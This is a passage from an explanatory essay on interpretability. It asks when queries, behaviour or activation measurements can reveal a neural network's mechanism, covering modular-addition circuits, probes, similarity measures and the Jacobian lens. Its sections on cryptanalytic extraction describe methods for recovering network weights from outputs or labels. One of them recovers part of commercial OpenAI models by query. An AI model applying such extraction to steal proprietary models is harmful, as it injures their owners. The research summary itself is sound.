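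Hidden symmetries can occur even in networks with no redundant units. Grillo and Montúfar construct networks from which no unit can be removed without changing the function, but whose weights can still vary continuously, in ways other than reordering or rescaling, while the function stays the same. So even when a network is as small as its function allows, that function can leave the weights, and perhaps the mechanism, partly undetermined.

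### Second differences

Cryptographers have done most of the later work on recovering weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compared the weights to the secret key of a cipher, which an attacker tries to work out by choosing inputs and studying the outputs. Their method measures kinks with a second difference. If a first-layer unit with incoming weights **w** is exactly at its switching point on the input **x**, and no other unit is, then for a small step $\varepsilon$ in a direction $\Delta$,

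$$\frac{f(\mathbf{x}+\varepsilon\Delta)+f(\mathbf{x}-\varepsilon\Delta)-2f(\mathbf{x})}{\varepsilon} = g\,|\mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta|.$$

Here *g* is the unit's effect on the output through the later layers. Units that don't switch cancel out of the left side. In the one-input example, with a step of 0.1 around the kink at 1, the outputs are −1.5 at 1.1, −2.2 at 0.9 and −2 at 1. The sum is −1.5 − 2.2 + 4 = 0.3, and dividing by 0.1 gives the jump of 3.

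With more inputs, second differences in several directions give the relative sizes and signs of the weights. Suppose **w** is (2, −1) and *g* is 3. The second difference is 6 for a step along the first input and 3 for a step along the second. For a step along both, it is 3 × |2 − 1| = 3. It would be 9 if the two weights had the same sign, so their signs must be opposite. The weights are therefore proportional to either (2, −1) or (−2, 1), but second differences can't distinguish the two because the formula takes an absolute value.

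This is why the method has two stages. The first finds each unit's weights up to scale and an overall sign, and the second finds the sign. After completing both stages for a layer, the investigator can calculate that layer's activations and treat the next layer as the first.

The second stage, recovering the signs, can be the harder one. If the investigator can change one unit's sum while holding the rest of the layer still, she can find its sign by seeing on which side the output stays constant, because the unit is off there. But she cannot move all the units independently in a layer with more units than the input has dimensions. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, recount that the 2020 method relied on guessing in that case. Guessing takes exponential time because each extra unit doubles the number of sign combinations,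 so 30 units have more than a billion. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and others found a way to recover the signs in polynomial time, which grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

Even so, the 2020 method was a large improvement in practice. On a network with 210 parameters (weights and biases), Rolnick and Körding's code used about 4.2 million queries, while Carlini and colleagues' used about 65,000. On a network with 420 parameters, the older code failed in all ten attempts. Carlini and colleagues did make the task easier by assuming that the investigator already knows the architecture. They also assumed that she can enter any input and see the output to full 64-bit precision.

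### Unknown architectures

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the first of these assumptions, that the architecture is known, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. They guess that a layer has one unit, then two, and so on, and run part of the recovery for each guess. If they guess ten units when there are eight, the weights they recover for the next layer end in two zeros, because the two extra units have no effect. The test for the overall sign of a unit's weights also fails if the guess is too low. Rolnick and Körding's theorem had already implied that behaviour can reveal the architecture, but Shen and colleagues claim the first complete demonstration on deep networks.

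Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, did the same for convolutional networks, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of an image. A unit's recovered weights are zero outside its patch, so the zeros reveal the patches' size and spacing. They report recovering the exact architecture of every network they tested.

### Labels instead of scores

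An image classifier computes a score for each class, but it may return only the label with the highest score. Labels contain much less information than the scores, at most 3.3 bits per query for ten classes. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that doubling all the scores or adding the same amount to each never changes the label, so no set of labels can determine the weights of the output layer.

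The hidden units still affect the shape of the surface that separates inputs labelled "cat" from inputs labelled "dog". This surface is flat where no unit switches, and it can bend where it crosses a unit's boundary. In a network with three inputs, a first-layer unit's boundary is a plane, and the surface crosses it along a line. Many planes contain any given line, but only one can contain two lines that run in different directions, so it takes two such crossings to find the unit's boundary.

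Carlini et al. (2025) published an algorithm based on these crossings and claimed that it runs in polynomial time. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) disputes this. The claim requires the investigator to find enough crossings for every unit, but Ito et al. found units in trained networks that almost never switch. A unit that is always off can be ignored because it never contributes to the output. But a unit that is almost always on affects every later layer, and the number of queries needed to find an input that switches it off grows exponentially with depth. If a unit never switches off, no number of queries will reveal its boundary.

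Their own remedy is to do without that boundary. A unit that stays on computes a linear function, and its effect is visible in the boundaries of units in the next layer. The resulting copy gives the same outputs as the original unless those units switch, which they almost never do. So the objection seems right about recovering every weight, but it matters much less if the aim is a copy that behaves the same way.

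Polynomial time can also be very long. Chen and colleagues report that sorting 2,000 crossings by unit would take 847 hours with the 2025 method and about a minute with theirs. The 2025 timings excluded this step, and other parts of that work used information from inside the network. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) claim the first complete recovery of trained deep networks from labels alone. An earlier demonstration had used a network with artificial weights.

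These results from the 2020 paper and two label-only papers of 2026 give an idea of the sizes that researchers have reached:

| Work | Year | Information used | Network | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 2020 | Exact outputs | 784 inputs, 128 hidden units | All 100,480 parameters, with about 3 million queries |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2020 | Exact outputs | 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 | All 4,020 parameters, with about 370,000 queries |
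| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | Labels | 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 | Two layers and 26 units of the third, up to sign |
| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | Labels, plus internal gradients to find crossings | 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 and one of 64 | The first layer and 238 of 256 units in the second, up to sign |
| Ito and colleagues | 2026 | Labels | Four or six hidden layers of 16 | All units except those that are always or almost always off |

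Ito and colleagues also tested their method of finding signs on a larger network, with five hidden layers of 128 units, and correctly found 506 of the 510 signs they checked. Their complete copies of the smaller networks gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the figure doesn't measure how often the copies agree with the originals on the images of digits and clothes that the networks had learned to classify. Agreement also doesn't show that the weights are right. When Biswas and colleagues stopped using the true weights to help find the signs, they got more of the signs wrong, but their reconstructed networks still agreed closely with the originals.

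### Language models

These networks are small by current standards, and methods that rely on kinks do not work with a smooth activation function, which has none. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this was the only one of their assumptions they could not relax. Fefferman proved in 1994 that, under certain conditions, the outputs of a network with the smooth activation function tanh still determine its architecture and weights, up to symmetries like those above. But such a proof need not provide a practical way to find the weights.

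The final layer of a language model is much easier to recover than the rest. It multiplies a list of activations by a matrix to score every item in the vocabulary, which is usually much larger than the list. Suppose a layer turns two activations into three scores. Every set of scores it can produce lies on one plane in three-dimensional space, so a few outputs are enough to find the plane and show that there are two activations. The outputs don't show which directions in the plane correspond to those activations, because any other pair of axes would give the same scores if the earlier layers compensated.

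Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered this matrix, up to symmetries, for two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The matrices showed that the models' final layers take 1,024 and 2,048 activations, respectively. They also found the corresponding number for gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost less than $2,000. They describe their attack as the first to extract precise information from inside a production language model by queries alone. It recovers a single linear layer, not the weights of the earlier layers, which perform most of the model's computation.

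Even with a complete copy of the network, an investigator would be in the same position as its makers, who have every weight but no explanation of what the weights do.

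## When can behaviour not tell two mechanisms apart?

For many ReLU networks, the right queries determine the weights, yet researchers keep finding pairs of networks that behave alike but work differently. Both can be true because "behaving alike" has at least three meanings. Two networks may be equally accurate, like He and colleagues' parity networks, which all reached 100% accuracy with circuits of different sizes. Queries are most likely to distinguish networks in this case, because the same right answers can come with different output scores. Two networks may also give equal outputs on every input tested so far, as the counting and comparing networks do on zeros and ones, but still differ on an untested input. Finally, they may compute the same function, with equal outputs on every input they can receive, in which case no query can distinguish them.

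### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that had learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their networks added numbers modulo 59, so the correct answer was the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. For each of the 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, a network scored all 59 possible answers, and the one with the highest score was its output.

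Such a network first turns each number into a list of activations, called its embedding. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed most closely, the embeddings formed circles. For a modulus *p*, the number *a* sat at the point

$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = 2\pi k/p,$$

where *k* is a whole number that differs from one circle to the next.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two input numbers. It does this by multiplying coordinates, since $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$, and a similar formula gives the sine. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points. That midpoint lies in the direction of their average angle or directly opposite, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the line identifies the answer. For a candidate answer *c*, the scores are

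$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Two numbers close together on the circle have a midpoint near the edge and get strong scores, while two numbers on nearly opposite sides get weak ones.

The algorithms also need different components. Clock needs multiplication, which a transformer can get from attention, the part that decides from the inputs how much information to take from each position. Pizza needs only absolute values, and two ReLU units can compute one, as the comparing network for XOR does. The step that looks hardest is doubling the line's angle, but

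$$\cos 2t = \big(|\cos t| - |\sin t|\big)\big(|\cos t| + |\sin t|\big),$$

and the second bracket always lies between 1 and about 1.41, so the first bracket is a rough substitute for $\cos 2t$.

Take *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, and consider pairs that add up to 3 modulo 7:

| Inputs | Clock: score for 3 | Clock: next best score | Pizza: score for 3 | Pizza: next best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
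| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 4 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 0 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Both algorithms answer 3 every time, so someone who sees only the answers can't tell which one is running. The scores distinguish them, because the Clock score for the right answer is always 1, while the Pizza score for it depends on the difference between the inputs. With an even modulus and a single circle, the answers would distinguish them too. On a circle of 12 numbers, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and every Pizza score is zero, which leaves the Pizza algorithm with no basis for choosing an answer.

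Zhong and colleagues found the same contrast between two trained networks that both answered perfectly, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which cannot multiply. The constant-attention network's scores for the right answer varied with the difference between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. When they removed all but one circle from this network's embeddings, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in its scores. The Clock formula explained about 75%, a fairly good fit for the wrong formula, because the two share a factor. With one circle left, the network got only 32.8% of pairs right and failed completely at certain differences between the inputs. The intact network avoids these failures because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

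Scores also have limits as evidence. Zhong and colleagues identify the Pizza algorithm by its pattern of scores rather than by a particular circuit, and the circuits they found in trained networks were more complicated than the textbook version. Clock and Pizza are also not the only possibilities. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained had circular embeddings by their criterion, and they left the rest for later work. Among the circular ones, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention was strengthened, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

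### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem gives the conditions under which remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

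A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, but units can still produce approximate lists. With a modulus of 7, a unit that follows the wave $\cos(2\pi x/7)$, where *x* is the sum, is positive for the sums 6, 0 and 1. A unit that follows the faster wave $\cos(4\pi x/7)$ is positive for 3, 0 and 4. Only 0 is on both lists. A network adds scores instead of comparing lists, with a similar effect. When the sum is 0, the first wave alone gives the answer 0 a score of 1 and the runners-up 0.62. Adding the second wave changes these scores to 2 and 0.40.

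McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network uses random frequencies (the values of *k*), the number of such waves it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, five frequencies for a modulus of 59, or nine for a modulus of 5,900, are enough to give at least a 90% chance that the right answer beats all the others by more than a tenth of its score. In the Clock, Pizza and ordinary feed-forward networks they trained, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus. Single units from the three kinds of network had similar activation curves when they renumbered the inputs to remove differences in frequency.

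McCracken and colleagues describe a template that allows different implementations, and they accept that Clock and Pizza circuits compute their features differently, so their account is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' measurements. Whether the two circuits count as one algorithm or two depends on which differences the investigator ignores. The shared template explains why a handful of frequencies is enough, but we need the Pizza formula to predict which sums a network will get wrong with only one circle left.

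McCracken and colleagues also suggest that networks trained on other group operations will have similar structure, but this deserves more caution. They describe an earlier attempt to explain both modular addition and the composition of permutations with a single algorithm. Another team then examined permutation networks trained under the same conditions and found a different mechanism. McCracken and colleagues think their own account fits that mechanism too, but they present universality beyond modular addition as a conjecture to test.

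### Two networks that draw the same skull

Matching outputs on every tested input is a stronger condition than equal accuracy, but it still doesn't determine the mechanism. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the parents of each new generation from 15 images at a time. The site slightly changed the networks behind the images each generation and set no target image.

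Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into layers without changing its computation. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the original's colours. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting weights to reduce errors. They call the two pictures effectively identical, but the networks could still differ at coordinates between the pixels.

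Each hidden unit has one activation per pixel, so its activations also form a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures are symmetric from the early layers on, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. There are only 24 distinct pictures. In the trained copy, the pictures are irregular patchworks, and left–right symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers.

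Changing single weights gave a second kind of evidence. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made an eye wink, while the rest of the skull stayed recognisable. In the copy, changing a single weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose the printed examples to try to show both networks at their best, but they also published every weight change.

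Kumar and colleagues checked whether the copy contains the same tidy features spread across many units, so that no single unit shows them. They looked at combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions, but the copy remained disorganised. They report similar results for two other Picbreeder images and for copies built with ReLU units.

They suspect that large language models have the same problem, but their evidence for this is weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals in all three. These six answers are only behavioural evidence, so they can't show whether GPT-3 had two mechanisms for adding or one that certain words disrupted. The skull networks are better evidence because the investigators could inspect every unit in both.

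### A loop and a chain

He and colleagues built two networks whose behaviour matches exactly. Each has four units that are either on or off, and all four update together in discrete steps. In the recurrent network, every unit reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. The units follow this rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. In the feed-forward chain, unit 1 receives no connections and updates at random, and each later unit copies the one before it, correctly about 69.7% of the time.

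The input is the starting state of unit 1. The output, two updates later, is the state of unit 1 in the recurrent network and of unit 3 in the chain. Without noise, both outputs equal the input. In the chain, the input is simply copied twice. In the recurrent network, unit 1 ends up with the parity of units 2, 3 and 4, which have each just computed a parity of their own. With $x_i$ for the starting state of unit *i*, the total is

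$$(x_1+x_3+x_4)+(x_1+x_2+x_4)+(x_1+x_2+x_3) = 3x_1+2(x_2+x_3+x_4),$$

which is odd exactly when $x_1$ is 1. The other three starting states cancel.

The chain and the recurrent network are also equally noisy. In the chain, the output equals the input when both copies are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.697^2 + 0.303^2$, or about 0.578. For the recurrent network, subtracting 0.5 from each of the four reliabilities and doubling the results gives 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70. Their product is 0.155, and the output equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, again about 0.578. This holds for all 16 starting states.

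He and colleagues measure what an experiment can establish with a quantity they call information distance. It is the evidence per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest mechanism that would make a claim false, assuming that the investigator divides her trials among the permitted experiments as well as possible:

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big).$$

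Here $\theta$ is the true mechanism, $\theta'$ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false, $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on experiment *a*, and $P^a_\theta$ gives the probabilities of that experiment's outcomes under $\theta$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under $\theta$ to its probability under $\theta'$, averaged over the outcomes that $\theta$ produces.

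For example, suppose the claim is that the output depends on the input. The nearest mechanism that would make it false produces an output that matches the input half the time, so

$$D^* = 0.578\ln\frac{0.578}{0.5} + 0.422\ln\frac{0.422}{0.5} \approx 0.012.$$

He and colleagues prove that a test with an error rate of at most $\alpha$ needs at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average if it is to be certain to establish a true claim. For an error rate of 5%, the minimum average here is about 250 trials.

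Suppose the claim is that the network contains a loop. The chain has no loop, but it gives every outcome the same probability as the recurrent network does. Each ratio of these probabilities is therefore 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the information distance is 0. Any test that limits false positives to 5% will detect the real loop at most 5% of the time, however many trials it uses.

Recording inside the network quickly distinguishes the two mechanisms. After one update, unit 2 of the recurrent network gives the parity of units 1, 3 and 4. If exactly one of units 3 and 4 starts on, unit 2 will usually be in the opposite state to the input, whereas in the chain it usually copies the input. Starting from even odds, an investigator who records one interior unit reaches odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and one who records all four units reaches them in about four. These figures allow for a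 sensor that gives false readings in 10% of trials. The slowest of the internal recordings that He and colleagues compared took 53 trials.

They built the pair to study integrated information, a quantity that depends on a system's mechanism. Roughly, it measures how much of a system's influence over its own past and next states would be lost if the system were cut into parts in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain, where no connections lead into unit 1, so a cut there removes no influence. Integrated information theory identifies this quantity with consciousness, which many researchers contest. The example doesn't depend on that claim, because the two networks differ in mechanism either way.

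The match also depends on when the investigator compares the networks. If she compares unit 1 of the recurrent network with unit 2 of the chain after one update, their probabilities of being on can differ by as much as 0.48. If she uses the chain's last unit after three updates, the largest difference is 0.07. Fixing a different delay in advance doesn't remove the general problem, because for any recurrent network of this kind and any delay, He and colleagues construct a feed-forward network with the same behaviour at that delay. They do this by giving each time step its own layer. Copying four units over two updates this way takes 12 units, so a limit on size could rule out that copy but not the chain, which has only four units.

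### Why weights can still be recoverable

This is consistent with the recovery of weights from queries, which requires a restricted family of networks, exact outputs and a free choice of inputs. In modular addition, the inputs are whole numbers, so an investigator cannot search for a kink between 3 and 4. The network with constant attention is equivalent to a ReLU network that takes embeddings as its inputs, so she could look for kinks if she could enter any embedding, but that would require access to part of the network's interior.

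The evolved skull network uses functions such as sines and Gaussians, which have no kinks, and a picture that looks right to the eye is much less precise than the 64-bit outputs in the cryptographers' experiments. The networks of He and colleagues start each trial in one of 16 states and return one noisy bit. Averaging over many trials removes the noise, but both networks produce the same probabilities.

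Assuming that the system belongs to a restricted family matters even when the outputs are exact and the inputs unlimited. For example, a short program with no hidden units could compute the one-input function from the discussion of kinks, 3 ReLU(*x* − 1) − 2 ReLU(2 − *x*). It would return 2*x* − 4 below 1, 5*x* − 7 between 1 and 2, and 3*x* − 3 above 2. An investigator who assumed a ReLU network with two hidden units would recover weights that reproduce the function but describe units that don't exist. The theorems on recovering weights apply only if the system belongs to the family, and they can't be used to establish that it does. An engineer can check this in an artificial network's code, but a physiologist who wants to know whether a circuit contains a loop has to trace the connections or record from the cells.

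## What do measurements of whole populations of units reveal?

A recording of 1,000 units on 1,000 inputs contains a million numbers, too many to read a mechanism from directly, so researchers summarise them. They can compare how the whole population responds to different inputs, train a probe to read one variable from the activations, or follow how the activations change over time. Each summary discards some information, and the claims it can support depend on what it discards.

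### Similarity between populations

*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) describes a population by how differently it responds to each pair of inputs. For *N* inputs, these differences form an *N* × *N* table called a representational dissimilarity matrix. Investigators can compare a network's matrix with a brain's without deciding which unit corresponds to which cell.

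Suppose two networks each have two units and see four objects:

| Object | First network: units 1 and 2 | Second network: units 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small blue | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Small red | 5, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Large blue | 0, 5 | 4, 7 |
| Large red | 5, 5 | 7, 3 |

If we plot each pair of activations as a point, the second network's points are the first network's points rotated by about 53 degrees and then shifted up by 4. Rotating and shifting points doesn't change the distances between them. In both networks, objects that differ in one property are 5 apart and objects that differ in both are 7.07 apart, so the two matrices are identical. But unit 1 responds only to colour in the first network, and to both colour and size in the second.

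Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, reduces the comparison to one number between 0 and 1. Let *X* and *Y* hold the two networks' activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's mean. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

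where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, the entries of $X^\top Y$ are 15, 20, 15 and −20, whose squares add up to 1,250. The denominator is also 1,250, so CKA is 1.

Unlike rotation, which leaves CKA the same even though it changes what each unit responds to, stretching the activations can change the score. Suppose we double the activation of unit 2 in the first network and halve its outgoing weights. The output stays the same by the rescaling symmetry, but CKA between the old and new activations is only 0.86. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) therefore treats the changes that don't affect a measure as part of the measure's scientific meaning.

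Researchers often ignore rotations deliberately. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that two populations can arrange the same information in the same way but divide it differently among their units. A score that required individual units to match would make the populations look more different than they are. This matters for brain scans, which don't separate individual cells.

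It's a poor choice for questions about particular units. If unit 1 were removed, the first network would lose all its information about colour, but in the second network a later layer could recover everything from unit 2, which has a different activation for each object. A measure called soft matching does distinguish the two networks. When networks have equal numbers of units, it pairs the units one to one as closely as possible and averages the correlations (*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, 2025). Here it gives 0.6. But networks can spread the same features over their units in different arrangements, so a low score of this kind doesn't show that they represent different things (*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, 2025).

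The choice of inputs can also affect the result. For example, one network might distinguish the angles of a bar more finely near vertical, and another more finely near horizontal. Their codes are the same apart from a quarter turn of the bar, but their dissimilarity matrices differ. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) shows that symmetries in the inputs can change similarity scores in this way, and finds the effect in trained vision models given rotated images.

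### Linear probes

Similarity scores compare populations but don't show what either one represents. An investigator can train a linear probe to find out whether a population carries information about a particular property. She runs the network on labelled inputs, records the activations **h**, and chooses weights **w** and a bias *b* so that **w** · **h** + *b* is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. The network's own weights stay fixed. She then tests the probe on inputs that she didn't use to train it.

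If the probe is accurate, a weighted sum of the activations can extract the information, but the network may not use it. In the counting network for XOR, the hidden activations on (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are (0,0), (1,0), (1,0) and (2,1). The difference $h_1 - h_2$ is 0, 1, 1 and 1, so a probe can detect perfectly whether at least one input is 1. But the output depends only on $h_1 - 2h_2$. If we add 2 to $h_1$ and 1 to $h_2$, the probe's reading rises by 1 and the output stays the same. A layer usually has many directions along which activations can vary without affecting the next step.

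An accurate probe also does not show that the network computed the variable. A network can lose information about its input but cannot add any, so anything that can be decoded from a late layer could in principle be decoded from the input with a powerful enough decoder. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, note that sophisticated decoders can already read an object's category from early visual areas of the brain. Later areas make the category easier to separate from details such as the object's orientation.

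A powerful probe may also learn the task itself, rather than reveal what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. If the real task is to identify each word's part of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always count as a verb. The network cannot have learned these labels, but a probe can still learn them if it can identify each word from the activations and memorise its label. The probe will then also label the same words correctly in new sentences.

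Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of 5 percentage points, so its 95% is weak evidence that the network organises words by part of speech. They found that popular probes of ELMo, a language model from 2018, had low selectivity. Probes of ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech, but probes of its second layer were substantially more selective.

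The best choice of probe depends on the question. If we want to know how much information the activations contain, we should use the best decoder we can train without overfitting. If we want to know what the next layer could easily extract, a linear probe is the better model, because each unit in that layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. A control task helps with the second question by measuring how much the probe can memorise, but it doesn't show whether the next layer actually extracts the variable.

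### When is a response a representation?

Pohl and colleagues give four criteria for judging a claim that a neural response *r* represents a feature *s*. They state three of them in terms of entropy *H*, which measures how much a variable varies, and mutual information *I*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With *n* for any other feature of the situation, they are

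$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}, \qquad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r\mid s)}{H(r\mid s)}.$$

A response is sensitive to a feature *s* if we can infer *s* from the response, and specific to *s* if we can infer the response from *s*. It is invariant to other features if they don't affect it when *s* is fixed.

The two networks with coloured objects as input show why sensitivity isn't enough. Let *s* be colour and *n* size, with all four objects equally common. In the first network, unit 1 has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1, because its activation and the colour determine each other. In the second, unit 1 also has a sensitivity of 1, because activations of 0 and 4 mean blue and activations of 3 and 7 mean red. But its activation carries two bits, only one of which is about colour, so its specificity is 0.5 and its invariance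 to size is 0. If we score each pair of units as a single response, the two networks get identical results.

A probe's accuracy can underestimate a population's sensitivity to a feature, but not overestimate it. For example, a linear probe can't read the XOR of two input bits from the bits themselves, although they determine it completely. So if a probe beats chance on new inputs, the information is there, but it may also be there when a probe fails. For the same reason, a probe may read one feature better than another only because the second is in a form that the probe can't use.

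Confounded features can also mislead. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples, using a variety that is red when ripe. Cells that respond only to colour will seem to represent ripeness. Experimenters can check for this by holding colour fixed, or by using a variety that can be green when ripe, and testing whether the response still carries information about ripeness.

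The fourth criterion is functionality, which Pohl and colleagues define causally and which requires later processing to use the information. In one of their examples, Salzman and others stimulated cells in a monkey's brain that responded most strongly to a certain direction of motion, and the monkey's reports of what it saw shifted towards that direction. Most probing studies of language models measure only sensitivity. Barez and colleagues say the boom in such studies between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of the information in activations.

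### Verbalizable representations in language models

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built the effect on the output into the measurement itself. They wanted to find the concepts that Anthropic's Claude models are ready to put into words, whether or not they do so. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activations would alter the activations of the final layer:

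$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The Jacobian lens is named after $J_\ell$, an average of Jacobians (matrices of first derivatives) over 1,000 prompts, every position *t* in the text, and every position *t*′ from *t* onwards. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into vocabulary scores gives one direction for each vocabulary item. Moving the activations along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later.

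They call the region defined by these directions the J-space. It contains only the states that can be produced by adding positive amounts of a few directions, usually 25 at most. It is not a subspace in the usual sense. A subspace containing all the directions may include every possible state, because there are more vocabulary items than activations. With two activations, three directions and a limit of one direction at a time, the J-space would be three rays from the origin rather than the whole plane. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory that inspired the work, comment in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the same units also carry everything outside the J-space. They had expected the brain to have dedicated workspace cells.

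The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations, but it has a disproportionate effect on what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

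They also found the intermediate concepts by a separate method and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held roughly 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's figure fell to 6% when they prevented it from altering the J-space later in the network. CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions, so two networks could have similar scores even if they differ in the J-space part, which matters most here.

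In one experiment, the model used a readable representation for some tasks but not for others. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read a passage in Spanish and then do one of several tasks. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often for every task. When they replaced the Spanish direction with the French one, the model named French as the language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The model must have used information about the language for those tasks too, but not the representation that the lens had found.

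The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke lines at about the right place, but no character counts appeared in the readings until a question required the model to report the count. An empty reading, like a failed probe, is therefore no evidence that the information is absent. The lens also covers only concepts that have a single vocabulary item, and it doesn't show how concepts combine, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any indication of how they are related.

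Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model. He was persuaded by the main claim, that models keep intermediate results in a shared space which the lens can partly read. He replicated the multilingual experiments, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. For factual questions with a hidden step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so it is unclear whether the model used the intermediate concept at all. He suspects that the questions were too easy.

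Gurnee and colleagues also used CKA to compare how the word directions are arranged at different depths. They found three blocks of layers, which they interpret as input processing, workspace and output. Nanda found four or five overlapping bands in Qwen. He regards the lens as a way to find the variables a model stores rather than the steps that compute them.

### Fixed points

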